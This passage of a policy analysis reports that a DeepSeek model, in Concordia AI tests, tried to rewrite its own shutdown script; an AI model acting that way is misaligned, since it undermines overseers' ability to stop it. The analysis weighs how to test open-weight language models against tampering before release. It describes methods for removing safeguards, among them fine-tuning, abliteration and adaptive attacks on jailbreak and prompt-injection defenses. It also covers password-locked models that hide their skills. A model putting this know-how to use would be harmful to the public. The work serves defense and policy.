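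The researchers held out only prompting attacks for prediction, including the institute's attack and Cascade, a private method from the company Haize Labs that attacks over several turns of conversation. The study therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning results usually exceed prompting results. The researchers didn't hold out a weight attack and try to predict its results from the others, so the study gives no upper limit for new weight attacks.

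The success of untested tampering attacks would probably be harder to predict than that of untested prompting attacks. Across the 65 models, the prompting attacks' success rates had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The tampering attacks generally had weaker and more uneven correlations, both with one another and with the prompting attacks.

In a statistical analysis, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the success of all 11 attacks, so different attacks may exploit related weaknesses. If a new attack followed the same patterns, results from the existing attacks would help predict its success. But the most important pattern appeared to separate the two harmful fine-tuning attacks, which were the most damaging, from the other nine. A tester who had run only those nine might have missed the most damaging attacks.

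Che and colleagues compare tampering tests to designing a building for several times its expected load. This works for buildings because loads have a natural order, so a floor that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Attacks can't be ranked this way. For example, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted long fine-tuning but not attacks that put a relevant passage in the prompt.

Results on one test of dangerous capabilities may not carry over to another either. Che and colleagues gave the models a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. After they controlled for each model's ordinary WMDP score, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP was a poor predictor of results on the biology test.

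The usual test suites also omit some possible attacks. Tse and colleagues include distillation, in which an attacker trains a second model on the first one's answers. This leaves the protected weights unchanged, so a defense that makes those weights hard to retrain may not help.

### Hidden skills and missing skills

The best reason for optimism is that fine-tuning is very good at bringing out skills a model already has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise, then tried to recover the strong performance without the password.

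On programming, mathematics and other tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

Recovery was less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which they only marked answers right or wrong. This often worked, but the locked model had to get some answers right at first, and it did worse in mathematics, where the visible answers were very poor. These limits matter most when a model knows more than its testers, because they can't write good examples for it.

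In a toy experiment with very small models, researchers could still recover a skill they had hidden from the start of training, but they needed two to four times as much data as when they had hidden it afterwards.

Che and colleagues published results the following year that support the same conclusion. A single training step on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the WMDP score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

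For suppressed skills, then, the results of different attacks should converge at roughly the model's performance before suppression. After the best tampering attack, the models from seven of the eight unlearning methods scored between 57% and 71% on WMDP, compared with 70% for the original Llama model. The attacks recovered most of the lost performance, but for one method they stopped 13 points short. Either that method had removed some knowledge or the attacks were too weak to recover it, and we can't tell which from the scores.

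The developer can usually find this level without an attack, by running the dangerous-capability tests on a copy of the model from before it added the safeguards. A standard should require this wherever such a copy exists, and count the result alongside the attack results. If the earlier copy scores 70 and the strongest attack on the final model reaches 57, the cautious figure is 70.

There is no comparable level for skills the model never had. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models test only whether a method finds skills that some prompt could have reached. The experiments give little indication of what extensive further training or new tools might add. The researchers also did not try to make the hidden skills resistant to fine-tuning, which is what safeguard developers try to do.

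### Do results level off?

If more effort no longer raised scores, a tester could stop with some confidence. For refusals, the evidence is mostly against such a plateau. In all 72 of Zloczower and colleagues' runs on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end of the attack than at release.

They stress that the developer chooses a defense and publishes the weights before the attacker decides how long to train. The study also varied only the length of the attack, keeping the data, the training objective and the other settings fixed. A real attacker can change all of them, so a plateau in such an experiment shows only that one attack has stalled.

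The premise is stronger for added skills. Wallace and colleagues got small gains when they trained gpt-oss for hacking, which is evidence of a limit, but only for the methods and data they used.

### The record of broken defenses

Past research gives some evidence about whether later attack methods will be better, and the longest record is on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have proposed defenses against these images for years, and others have usually broken each defense soon afterwards.

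Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a major machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which their developers claimed could withstand an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, the slope that an attacker follows to find a damaging change. Some included a step with no usable slope, and others added randomness. The researchers replaced such steps with smooth approximations when they calculated the slope, and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

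The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The attacks did not invalidate the claims made for the better one, whose classifier still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly. So a defense can survive a determined attack, although this one's protection was far from complete.

The history is relevant to *Gradient Immunity*, which sets the gradient from known harmful examples to zero. This stops an attacker who follows the gradient in the ordinary way, but the attacker can look for another way to calculate one.

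Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They got past all 13 of the recent defenses they selected to illustrate different ideas.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the defenses with well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenses' inventors had tried. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. When Tramèr's team contacted the inventors, all but one group replied and accepted that the new attacks worked.

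No single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses, and the researchers conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. This is a serious problem for a fixed suite, because it is an automated set of attacks. A suite can catch safeguards that fail in familiar ways, but somebody also has to study how each safeguard works and design an attack for it.

The same pattern has appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. Against two of the prompt-injection defenses, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but a program that kept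 revising its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Across the three studies, researchers at least partly broke 32 of 34 defenses. They chose which defenses to attack, so the sample isn't random, and all three studies concern inputs to a model rather than changes to its weights. But someone with the weights has more options than someone who can only change the input, so there is little reason to expect safeguards against tampering to do better. Qi and colleagues' retests of TAR and RepNoise fit this pattern.

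The record is weaker evidence about models that pass because they lack a skill. The broken defenses were all meant to stop a system from doing something it could otherwise do, and the attackers only had to find a way around them. Someone who wants to add a skill has to find data, design training tasks and pay for computing. Better methods will probably reduce that work and expense too, but these studies don't show by how much.

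### What nine clean results are worth

Suppose a tester runs nine attacks, as many as Hossain and colleagues included in TamperBench, and none succeeds. Suppose also that the nine are independent random draws from all the attacks people might try, each with the same chance p of success. The probability that all nine fail is (1 − p)⁹. The highest value of p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the probability 5%:

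p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 28%

So more than a quarter of all possible attacks might work, even though the tester saw none that did. A larger suite lowers this figure, but many people will attack a popular model, and only one of them has to succeed. If each new attack has a 5% chance, the probability that 50 of them include at least one success is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The table applies the same two formulas to larger suites.

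| Attacks tested, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still possible | Chance of a success in 50 new attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | Over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 92% |
| 299 | 1% | 39% |
| 2,921 | 0.1% | 5% |

The last column shows the highest risk that the tests don't rule out, and the true risk may be much lower. Still, to rule out a greater than 5% chance that any of the next 50 attacks succeeds, a tester would need to run about 2,900 attacks with no successes.

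Even this calculation favors the developer too much, because it assumes that attackers pick their methods at random. Attackers read about the safeguard and choose the method most likely to defeat it, so the average success rate estimated by random testing understates their chances. When Kuo and colleagues used abliteration against SEAM, a well-chosen setting worked far better than a random one.

Attackers can also copy one another's methods. After one of the 50 succeeds, the success rate of later attempts will be close to 100%.

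The tested attacks aren't independent either. Eight of the nine in TamperBench are forms of fine-tuning, so a safeguard that stops one is more likely to stop the others, and withstanding all nine is weaker evidence than withstanding nine unrelated attacks would be. The 28% figure therefore illustrates how little nine results could show even under ideal conditions, and isn't an estimate of the risk from any real model.

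### Predicting an attack that the tester left out

A standard can't remove this problem, but it can measure how badly its suite has missed in the past. One way is to leave out one class of attack at a time:

1. Run the full suite on a range of models.
2. Set aside all the results from one class, such as abliteration.
3. Use the remaining results to estimate each model's worst score.
4. Record how far the class left out exceeds the estimate, and repeat for every class.

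The shortfalls give a basis for the allowance that a developer subtracts for untried attacks. The Safety Gap Toolkit results for Llama show how this would work. Taking the score after harmful fine-tuning as the estimate and leaving out abliteration gives these shortfalls in biology, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Parameters | Harmful fine-tuning | Abliteration | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
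| 3 billion | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 70 billion | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

A tester who had seen only the two smaller models might have allowed 0.09 for untried attacks, far too little for the two larger ones. The allowance should therefore be based on models similar in size and training to the candidate.

The tester should leave out whole families of attacks. If the tester leaves out LoRA but keeps full fine-tuning, the two are so similar that the prediction will often look good, which is little evidence that it would hold for a new kind of attack. Even when the tester leaves out whole families, somebody has already invented every attack in the exercise, so the allowance should be at least as large as the largest shortfall on record.

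Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompting attacks. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77 when all four were prompting attacks, and at 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Even a correlation of 0.83 leaves about 31% of the variation unexplained, which is a lot when nobody can reverse the decision to release a model's weights.

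Evaluators can also use cost curves to predict the effect of larger budgets. Suppose a $30 attack brings a model to a score of 50, and each doubling of the budget has added 3 points. If the trend continues, the model will reach the threshold of 65 after five more doublings, at $960. Such a projection is a good reason to fail a model or test it further, but a poor reason to pass one, because the curve covers only one attack.

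Testers should also look for signs that their attacks are weak. Athalye and colleagues list several for image classifiers, and at least two apply to open-weight models. An attacker with more access should do at least as well as one with less, so if prompts get past the safeguards more often than fine-tuning does, the fine-tuning attack is probably too weak. An attack with no limit on its size should also always succeed. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so if even the longest attack fails, the tester should suspect a problem with the attack or its data before crediting the safeguard.

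### Outside teams and planted skills

People who choose their own methods represent real attackers better than a fixed list of attacks does. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The participants found successful attacks in every scenario, including those where all the fixed attacks had failed. They found 265 against one of the prompt-injection defenses and 178 against another. These were prompt attacks, and far fewer people have the skill and hardware to fine-tune a large model, so a similar contest for fine-tuning attacks would need fewer, better-equipped teams.

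A bounty, paid for each attack that exceeds the threshold, would give such teams a reason to keep trying after the obvious methods fail. If several capable teams with different backgrounds study the safeguard and none succeeds, that is much better evidence than the same number of failures from a standard suite. It still doesn't bound untested attacks, because the teams have limited time and people can keep attacking the published weights for years.

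The organizers could estimate how much evidence a team's failure to find a skill provides by testing the team on password-locked models, whose hidden skills the organizers already know. If the team finds the hidden skill in 20 of 20 such models, its chance of missing one could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If it finds only 10 of 20, finding nothing in the real candidate should not reassure anyone. Planted skills are probably easier to find than natural ones, so the test can identify a weak team more reliably than a strong one. It also doesn't measure how good a team is at adding new skills.

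### Proofs about weight changes

A mathematical certificate would avoid the need to try attacks one by one. For a model with weights θ, it would prove that the harm score H stays below the threshold after every change δ up to a certain size:

H(θ + δ) < T for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

The radius r is the largest distance the weights can move while the guarantee holds. Researchers have proved guarantees of this form for changes to an image, and Athalye and colleagues left two defenses with such proofs out of their study. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues describe research on verifiable mathematical boundaries as promising but not yet demonstrated at the scale of frontier models.

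A certificate's value would depend on how r compares with the distance an attack can cover. Adam, a common training method, changes each weight by up to about the learning rate at every step. Che and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 in two of their full fine-tuning attacks. For a model with 8 billion weights, one Adam step at that rate could move the model by up to:

0.00002 × √(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8

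A radius of 18 would then guarantee resistance to only about ten steps. Most real runs would take longer to cover that distance, because many weights move less than the maximum and later steps partly cancel earlier ones. But an attacker can raise the learning rate to cover it in fewer steps. Distance also doesn't reliably measure the effort an attack takes, since abliteration can make a large edit to the weights without any training.

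No certificate could cover every possible change, because someone could overwrite the weights with those of an uncensored model of the same shape. Any certificate with a radius large enough to include that model would be false. A proof would also require a precise definition of H, which is hard to write when harm means useful help with a weapon. A small certified radius might still protect users who weaken a model's refusals by accident, for example through a short fine-tuning run on harmless data, but it would do little against an attacker willing to make larger changes.

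### A cap on what attackers save

One useful quantity does have an upper bound that tests can establish, and it comes from attacking older models instead of the candidate. Suppose an attacker wants a model that reaches a dangerous score S. Let C_old(S) be the cheapest way to get there without the new release, and C_new(S) the cheapest way with it. The release saves the attacker:

C_old(S) − C_new(S) ≤ C_old(S)

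This holds because an attack can't cost less than zero. Any successful attack on an existing model also puts an upper limit on C_old(S), since the cheapest attack can't cost more than one already found. If a tester brings an existing open model to a score of 65 for $5,000, the new release can save an attacker at most $5,000 in reaching 65. Attacks discovered later on the new model can't raise that cap, and a cheaper attack on the old model lowers it.

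The cap limits only what the release adds, so if the existing model is already too dangerous, the new one may be too. Savings also matter more to some attackers than to others, because $5,000 is trivial for a government but may be enough to stop a teenager. The savings have to include expertise and time as well as money, or a model that is much easier to use could appear to save nothing. The total saving also grows with the number of people who benefit from the release.

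Developers could calculate such a cap only if they attacked existing models as seriously as their own. Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with those already available.

The cap also exists only for scores that somebody can already reach. If the best existing model stops at 65 and the new one might reach 80, the attacker's alternative is to build an equivalent model from scratch. For the small models in *Deep Ignorance*, that would cost about $43,000 in computing, which is a meaningful limit. A frontier model would cost far more than most attackers could pay, so the cap would exclude very little.

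## Who runs the tests, and what do current rules ask for?

Calculating such a cap requires attacking the older models first, and a developer preparing its own release has little reason to do that thoroughly. Developers have mostly chosen and run their own tests and judged the results themselves. Two Chinese documents from late 2026, a DeepSeek policy and the framework by Tse and colleagues, describe how a developer should decide whether to release open weights.

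### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on December 3, 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the candidate model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, then assigns a level.

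| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, risk mitigation, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
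| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line is a level of risk the company considers unacceptable. Exame describes the safety margin as the distance between that line and the risk left after mitigation. The levels apply to each area separately, so a model with mediocre general scores can still be L3 for hacking.

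DeepSeek thus uses the comparison with other models mainly to decide how much scrutiny a candidate gets, and the red lines to decide whether to release the most capable candidates. Combining a marginal test with a fixed limit is sensible. An L1 release can't raise the open-weight frontier, since the model is weaker than one people can already download.

The weak point is that another company's careless release can loosen the requirements for DeepSeek's models. If that company's model is over DeepSeek's red line for biology, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model becomes L1 and does not need the red-line analysis, which is required only from L2 upward. The boundary of L3 also moves. As closed models improve, a model that would be L3 this year may be L2 next year without being any less dangerous.

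#### Filters or fine-tuning?

*DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reports that DeepSeek must test open-weight candidates without the safeguards of its online service. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists this test only under L2, but *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) and ChinaTechNews both say it applies to every model DeepSeek intends to publish.

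All these accounts describe removing the service's filters, and none mentions fine-tuning attacks. The policy may still require fine-tuning attacks, but if it doesn't, the test measures only how the published weights behave unmodified, which is W(0) rather than W(B) in the earlier notation.

The difference could change a model's level under DeepSeek's rules. On ProtocolQA, gpt-oss scored just below the best competing open model when OpenAI had only removed its refusals, but above it after browsing and biology training. The rules would put gpt-oss in L1 based on the first score and L2 based on the second, though it might have stayed in L1 if the other model had received the same training.

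DeepSeek also plans to test a model's propensities and how well mitigations work, in addition to its capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). 刘 explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that can and also tends to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model, but it gives little reassurance about misuse of published weights, because a few dozen training examples can change a model's tendencies, as the attacks on refusals showed.

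#### An unpublished margin

The size of the safety margin is a matter of judgment. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit DeepSeek to publishing the full margin analysis for top-level models. Future model cards will have to name the risks DeepSeek evaluated and give its reasons for publishing the model.

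This is more than DeepSeek offered before. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited a source who said the company had tested its models for severe risks, but DeepSeek published no results. Still, if a margin exists only in internal records, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have accepted a smaller one. OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds for gpt-oss have the same problem.

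### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues are clearer about modified weights. They write that worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "should be treated as a necessary step for open-weight release", and they want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. Their framework applies only to models near the frontier in a dangerous field. It lists the kinds of tampering that tests should cover but sets no attack budget or passing score, so two developers could both follow it, test with very different effort and reach opposite decisions.

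The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release models in the green zone in full. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model take further measures. The developer might release the model in stages, give vetted researchers access, restrict downloads to approved users, or offer only a hosted version while evaluating the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

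Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. The company cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access through its hosted service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. Staging gave defenders time to prepare and would have let Z.AI stop if the partners had found something alarming. But it couldn't protect the weights once they were public. SC Media reported that a company now sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed.

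Restricting downloads to approved users is riskier than it sounds. Suppose 200 organizations receive the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them. The probability of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

For a model that would be unsafe in public, access on the developer's machines is much safer than a download for approved users.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in the training data, later training, architecture, the model's tools or the form of release. This would stop a developer from relying on old results for a new version. But the list covers only changes on the developer's side and leaves out new, better attacks, which can make a result obsolete even if the model stays the same.

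DeepSeek's document includes loss of control, while Tse and colleagues leave it out because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. ChinaTechNews reports that in later tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. This is one behavior in one model, but it is the kind of evidence that Tse and colleagues say would make them extend the framework.

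### Legal duties and official advice

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must also report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. Tse and colleagues note that these duties also apply to models released under open licenses.

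By itself, "adversarial testing" could mean a list of jailbreak prompts or an attack as elaborate as OpenAI's. The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show compliance, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter includes fine-tuning among the methods for bringing out a model's abilities, and calls for evaluators to match the skill of the people who might misuse it. A company that has signed the Code would therefore find it hard to defend testing a downloadable model with prompts alone. The company still decides which attackers are relevant and how to match them, so the Code does not set a fixed suite of tests.

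The EU rules also cover people who modify a model. According to Tse and colleagues, they become its provider once their modifications "significantly change its generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests treating the use of a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change. A third of the text used to train a *Deep Ignorance* model is about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times as many as the longest attack on it used. Someone who strips a model's safeguards will therefore usually stay far below the threshold. A malicious attacker wouldn't comply anyway, so a testing duty can reach only the first publisher in time.

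China's rules have mostly covered public online services inside the country, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Tse and colleagues say the framework calls on developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and their own responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. (Their text names version 2.0, but their reference is to 3.0.) These are recommendations, and a list of prohibited uses won't deter people who are unwilling to obey it.

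The UK AI Security Institute's paper on open-weight models is also advice. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeek has seen global surge despite model risks, US CAISI analysis says* (Whitford, 2025) reports that CAISI found security vulnerabilities. Downloads had already surged by then, so the analysis could warn users but couldn't affect the release.

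### Three kinds of tester

A developer can attack its own model, hire an evaluator or submit the model to a public body. The table compares what each tester usually contributes.

| | Developer | Hired evaluator | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before release | Full access, including copies from before the safeguards | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law or an agreement allows |
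| Computing | The most, with the original training software | Usually much less, unless the developer lends it | Depends on public funding |
| Hazardous data | In-house specialists and data | Some have specialist data of their own | May have access to classified material |
| Independence | Little | Partial, because the developer chooses and pays | Independent of the company, but not of politics |
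| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Taxpayers, or developers through fees |

The developer can probably mount the strongest attack, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. DeepSeek tries to reduce this conflict by separating the people who evaluate models from those who release them. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee will have at least seven members from teams including safety, legal, product and operations, and that outside experts may join when necessary. A separate evaluation team is an improvement, but all the committee's members except the invited experts work for the company that wants to release the model.

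Hired evaluators are freer to report bad news, but how much freer depends on the contract. METR, for instance, could publish its account of the gpt-oss review only with OpenAI's approval. A standard could require that the evaluator choose at least some of the attacks, get the model's weights instead of chat access, and be allowed to publish its scores without the developer's consent. Paying evaluators through a shared fund would also help, since an evaluator could then fail a model without risking its next contract with the developer.

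Companies often refuse to give weights to outsiders because somebody might steal them. This is a weak reason if the model will be public in a month, though the theft would matter a great deal if the model then failed the test. An attacked copy with no refusals and extra training in biology is more dangerous than the model itself, and each additional tester is another place from which it could leak. For the most hazardous work, evaluators should probably work on the developer's machines.

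Nobody needs permission to test a model that is already open. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) adversarially tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and called its built-in safeguards brittle in several high-risk areas. Such tests are valuable, but they come too late to change the decision to release the tested model.

A public body would be most useful for testing existing models, whose scores are the baseline for marginal comparisons. If ten developers each have to attack the same three rival models, they will run 30 separate tests, all with different settings. One public laboratory could test each model once and publish the scores for everyone to use. It could also hold dangerous test questions that no company should publish.

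Governments have their own interests, however. In its analysis of DeepSeek, CAISI discussed both security and the models' agreement with Chinese Communist Party messaging. That agreement may interest American officials, but it has nothing to do with whether an attacker can build a weapon. A Chinese company may be unwilling to send unreleased weights to an American agency, and an American company would have the same worry about a Chinese agency. Public laboratories in several countries could instead run the same suite on models that are already public and compare results, since large disagreements would show where the method was unreliable.

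The developer could run the main search and record every trial. An outside evaluator would then rerun the worst results and a random sample of the others, and add attacks of its own. If a developer had misreported 10% of its trials, a random sample of 20 would include at least one misreported trial about 88% of the time. A public body would maintain the baseline scores and check the evaluators, for example by having them test models with planted skills.

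### Public and secret attacks

Anyone can check a result from a public test suite, but developers can also train their models against it. Keeping the suite secret prevents this, but then outsiders have to trust the tester, and a developer whose model fails can't tell whether the attack was realistic or the tester made a mistake.

A standard can combine a public set of common attacks, which people will certainly try, with a reserved set that the developer doesn't see before submitting the model. The UK AI Security Institute's private prompting attack, which Che and colleagues used to check their predictions, shows that this is practical. The reserved set should include whole families of attack missing from the public set, because adding only a few new learning rates for LoRA would test much less.

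A tester can keep a set of attacks secret and still let outsiders check later that no one changed it. Before the tests begin, the tester publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When it retires the attacks, it releases the files so that outsiders can confirm that they match the fingerprint. If an attack is too dangerous to publish, a second accredited tester can check it instead.

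Secrecy wears off with use, because a developer that fails can change the model and try again. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing the reserved attacks through luck. With ten independent submissions, the chance of at least one pass is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The tester should limit the number of submissions, report how many a developer used, and draw new attacks after each failure. It should also tell the developer what kind of weakness it found without revealing the attack. Without these limits, developers could keep tuning the model until it passes, though the limits do slow honest developers down a little.

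### How long should a pass last?

New attacks will appear after release, so "passed" by itself soon becomes meaningless. Testers should always report a pass with the test suite's version number, the attack budget and the date, as in "passed version 2.1 at $64,000 in March 2027", so that somebody can check the claim later. When the suite changes, they should also run the new version on a few older models. This is easier with open weights, which remain available unchanged, than with hosted models, which companies update and withdraw.

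A pass should also expire, perhaps after a year, or sooner if a new attack uses up the allowance the developer left below the threshold. In the invented example with a threshold of 65, suppose the allowances are 3 points for measurement error, 5 for untried attacks and 4 for later improvements. A model that scored 52 would count as 64 and pass. If a new attack then raised its score to 62, the 10-point rise would exceed the 9 points allowed for untried attacks and later improvements, so the pass should lapse even though the measured score is still below the threshold. If the attack raised the score to 68, the model would be over the threshold, and the developer would have to treat this as an incident.

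A model's weights can stay in circulation after its pass expires, but the developer can no longer cite the old result when it reuses the same safeguard in its next model. Expiry also gives companies that build on the weights a reason to check them again, and hosting sites could use it to decide which models need closer attention.

Under a marginal criterion, once an attack has raised the old model's score from 52 to 62, every later model looks less dangerous by comparison unless the tester runs the same attack on that model too. Testers should therefore update the baseline and candidate scores together.

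#### When a released model fails

If a published model turns out to exceed the threshold, most of the useful measures are up to people other than its developer. Tse and colleagues see hosting sites as the natural place for access controls. These sites can check who is downloading a model and remove dangerous copies.

Finding those copies takes work because people rename and merge models. Researchers have developed ways to infer which base model a copy came from and to watermark weights so that the mark survives some modification, but a determined person can defeat both methods. Even an incomplete search would find many of the popular copies, although 10a Labs' experience with one account suggests that some would reappear elsewhere.

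Tse and colleagues also suggest watching for indirect signs of misuse, such as new patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models. Warning the people who can defend against the misuse may then do more good than trying to track down copies of the model. If the failure concerns hacking, software companies can look for the weaknesses that the model is good at finding, and if it concerns biology, DNA suppliers can tighten their screening.

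A tester who finds the new attack should warn those defenders and the hosting sites before publishing it. The delay should be short, because someone else may find it too, and people who rely on the model's safeguards need to know they no longer work.

### The case against a release gate

The most practical objection is cost. Frontier developers can pay for months of attacks, but a university group or a small company may have no staff to spare. According to Actualno, SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies in its October 2026 analysis, an average of about 95 each, and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them. These companies disclose little testing, and they have too many models for anyone to run a campaign like OpenAI's on each one. Most developers would ignore a rule that required this, or would stop publishing models.

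The remedy is to scale the tests to the model's capability. A developer could start by removing the refusals with a cheap attack and running the dangerous-capability tests on that copy and on the best existing open model. For a small model this takes hours and uses public tools. The result decides what comes next:

- A model far below the open frontier in every risk area needs only this screening and the standard public suite.
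- A model near the open frontier needs a full search over attack settings, and an outsider should rerun part of it.
- A model near the closed frontier needs specialist training attacks, independent teams and the reserved set.

Tse and colleagues and DeepSeek scale their requirements in broadly similar ways. Developers could also test one model per family, rather than dozens of close variants, and retest after any material change.

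Another objection is that a gate would block much of the good that open models do. Tse and colleagues list many such benefits. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines while they respond to an attack, hospitals can keep sensitive data on site, and people can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also keep a few firms from controlling the technology. Safety research depends on them too. Zloczower and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues, and Kuo and colleagues could find the flaws in published defenses because they had models to attack.

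Giving vetted researchers access preserves only part of the benefit of open release. Someone has to approve the researchers, and the list is likely to favor well-known institutions in rich countries. Wrongly blocking a model is therefore a loss. But a few weeks' delay for testing causes only a temporary loss, while a mistaken release is permanent. Developers can also remove a dangerous skill and publish the rest of the model. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities. An attack suite should test whether those reductions survive fine-tuning.

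The hardest objection is that if only American or European developers had to pass these tests before release, many users would download a Chinese model instead. The careful developers would then lose influence without making anyone safer. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models.

This argument was stronger before DeepSeek and Z.AI accepted conditions on their own releases. It also applies mainly to models that add no new danger. The gate matters most when a developer is about to publish a model more dangerous than any existing open one, because no rival has published an equivalent yet. Few companies can build such a model, so an agreement among them would need only a few signatories. It would also need a way to detect violations, and anyone with enough computing power can attack a published model and compare the result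 with its developer's claims.

Voluntary policies could still fail under commercial pressure. 刘 notes that, across the industry, companies' safety promises remain unproven where they conflict with business interests. DeepSeek's policy will be tested when the company has an L3 model ready, a competitor has just published one, and DeepSeek's own committee sets the safety margin.
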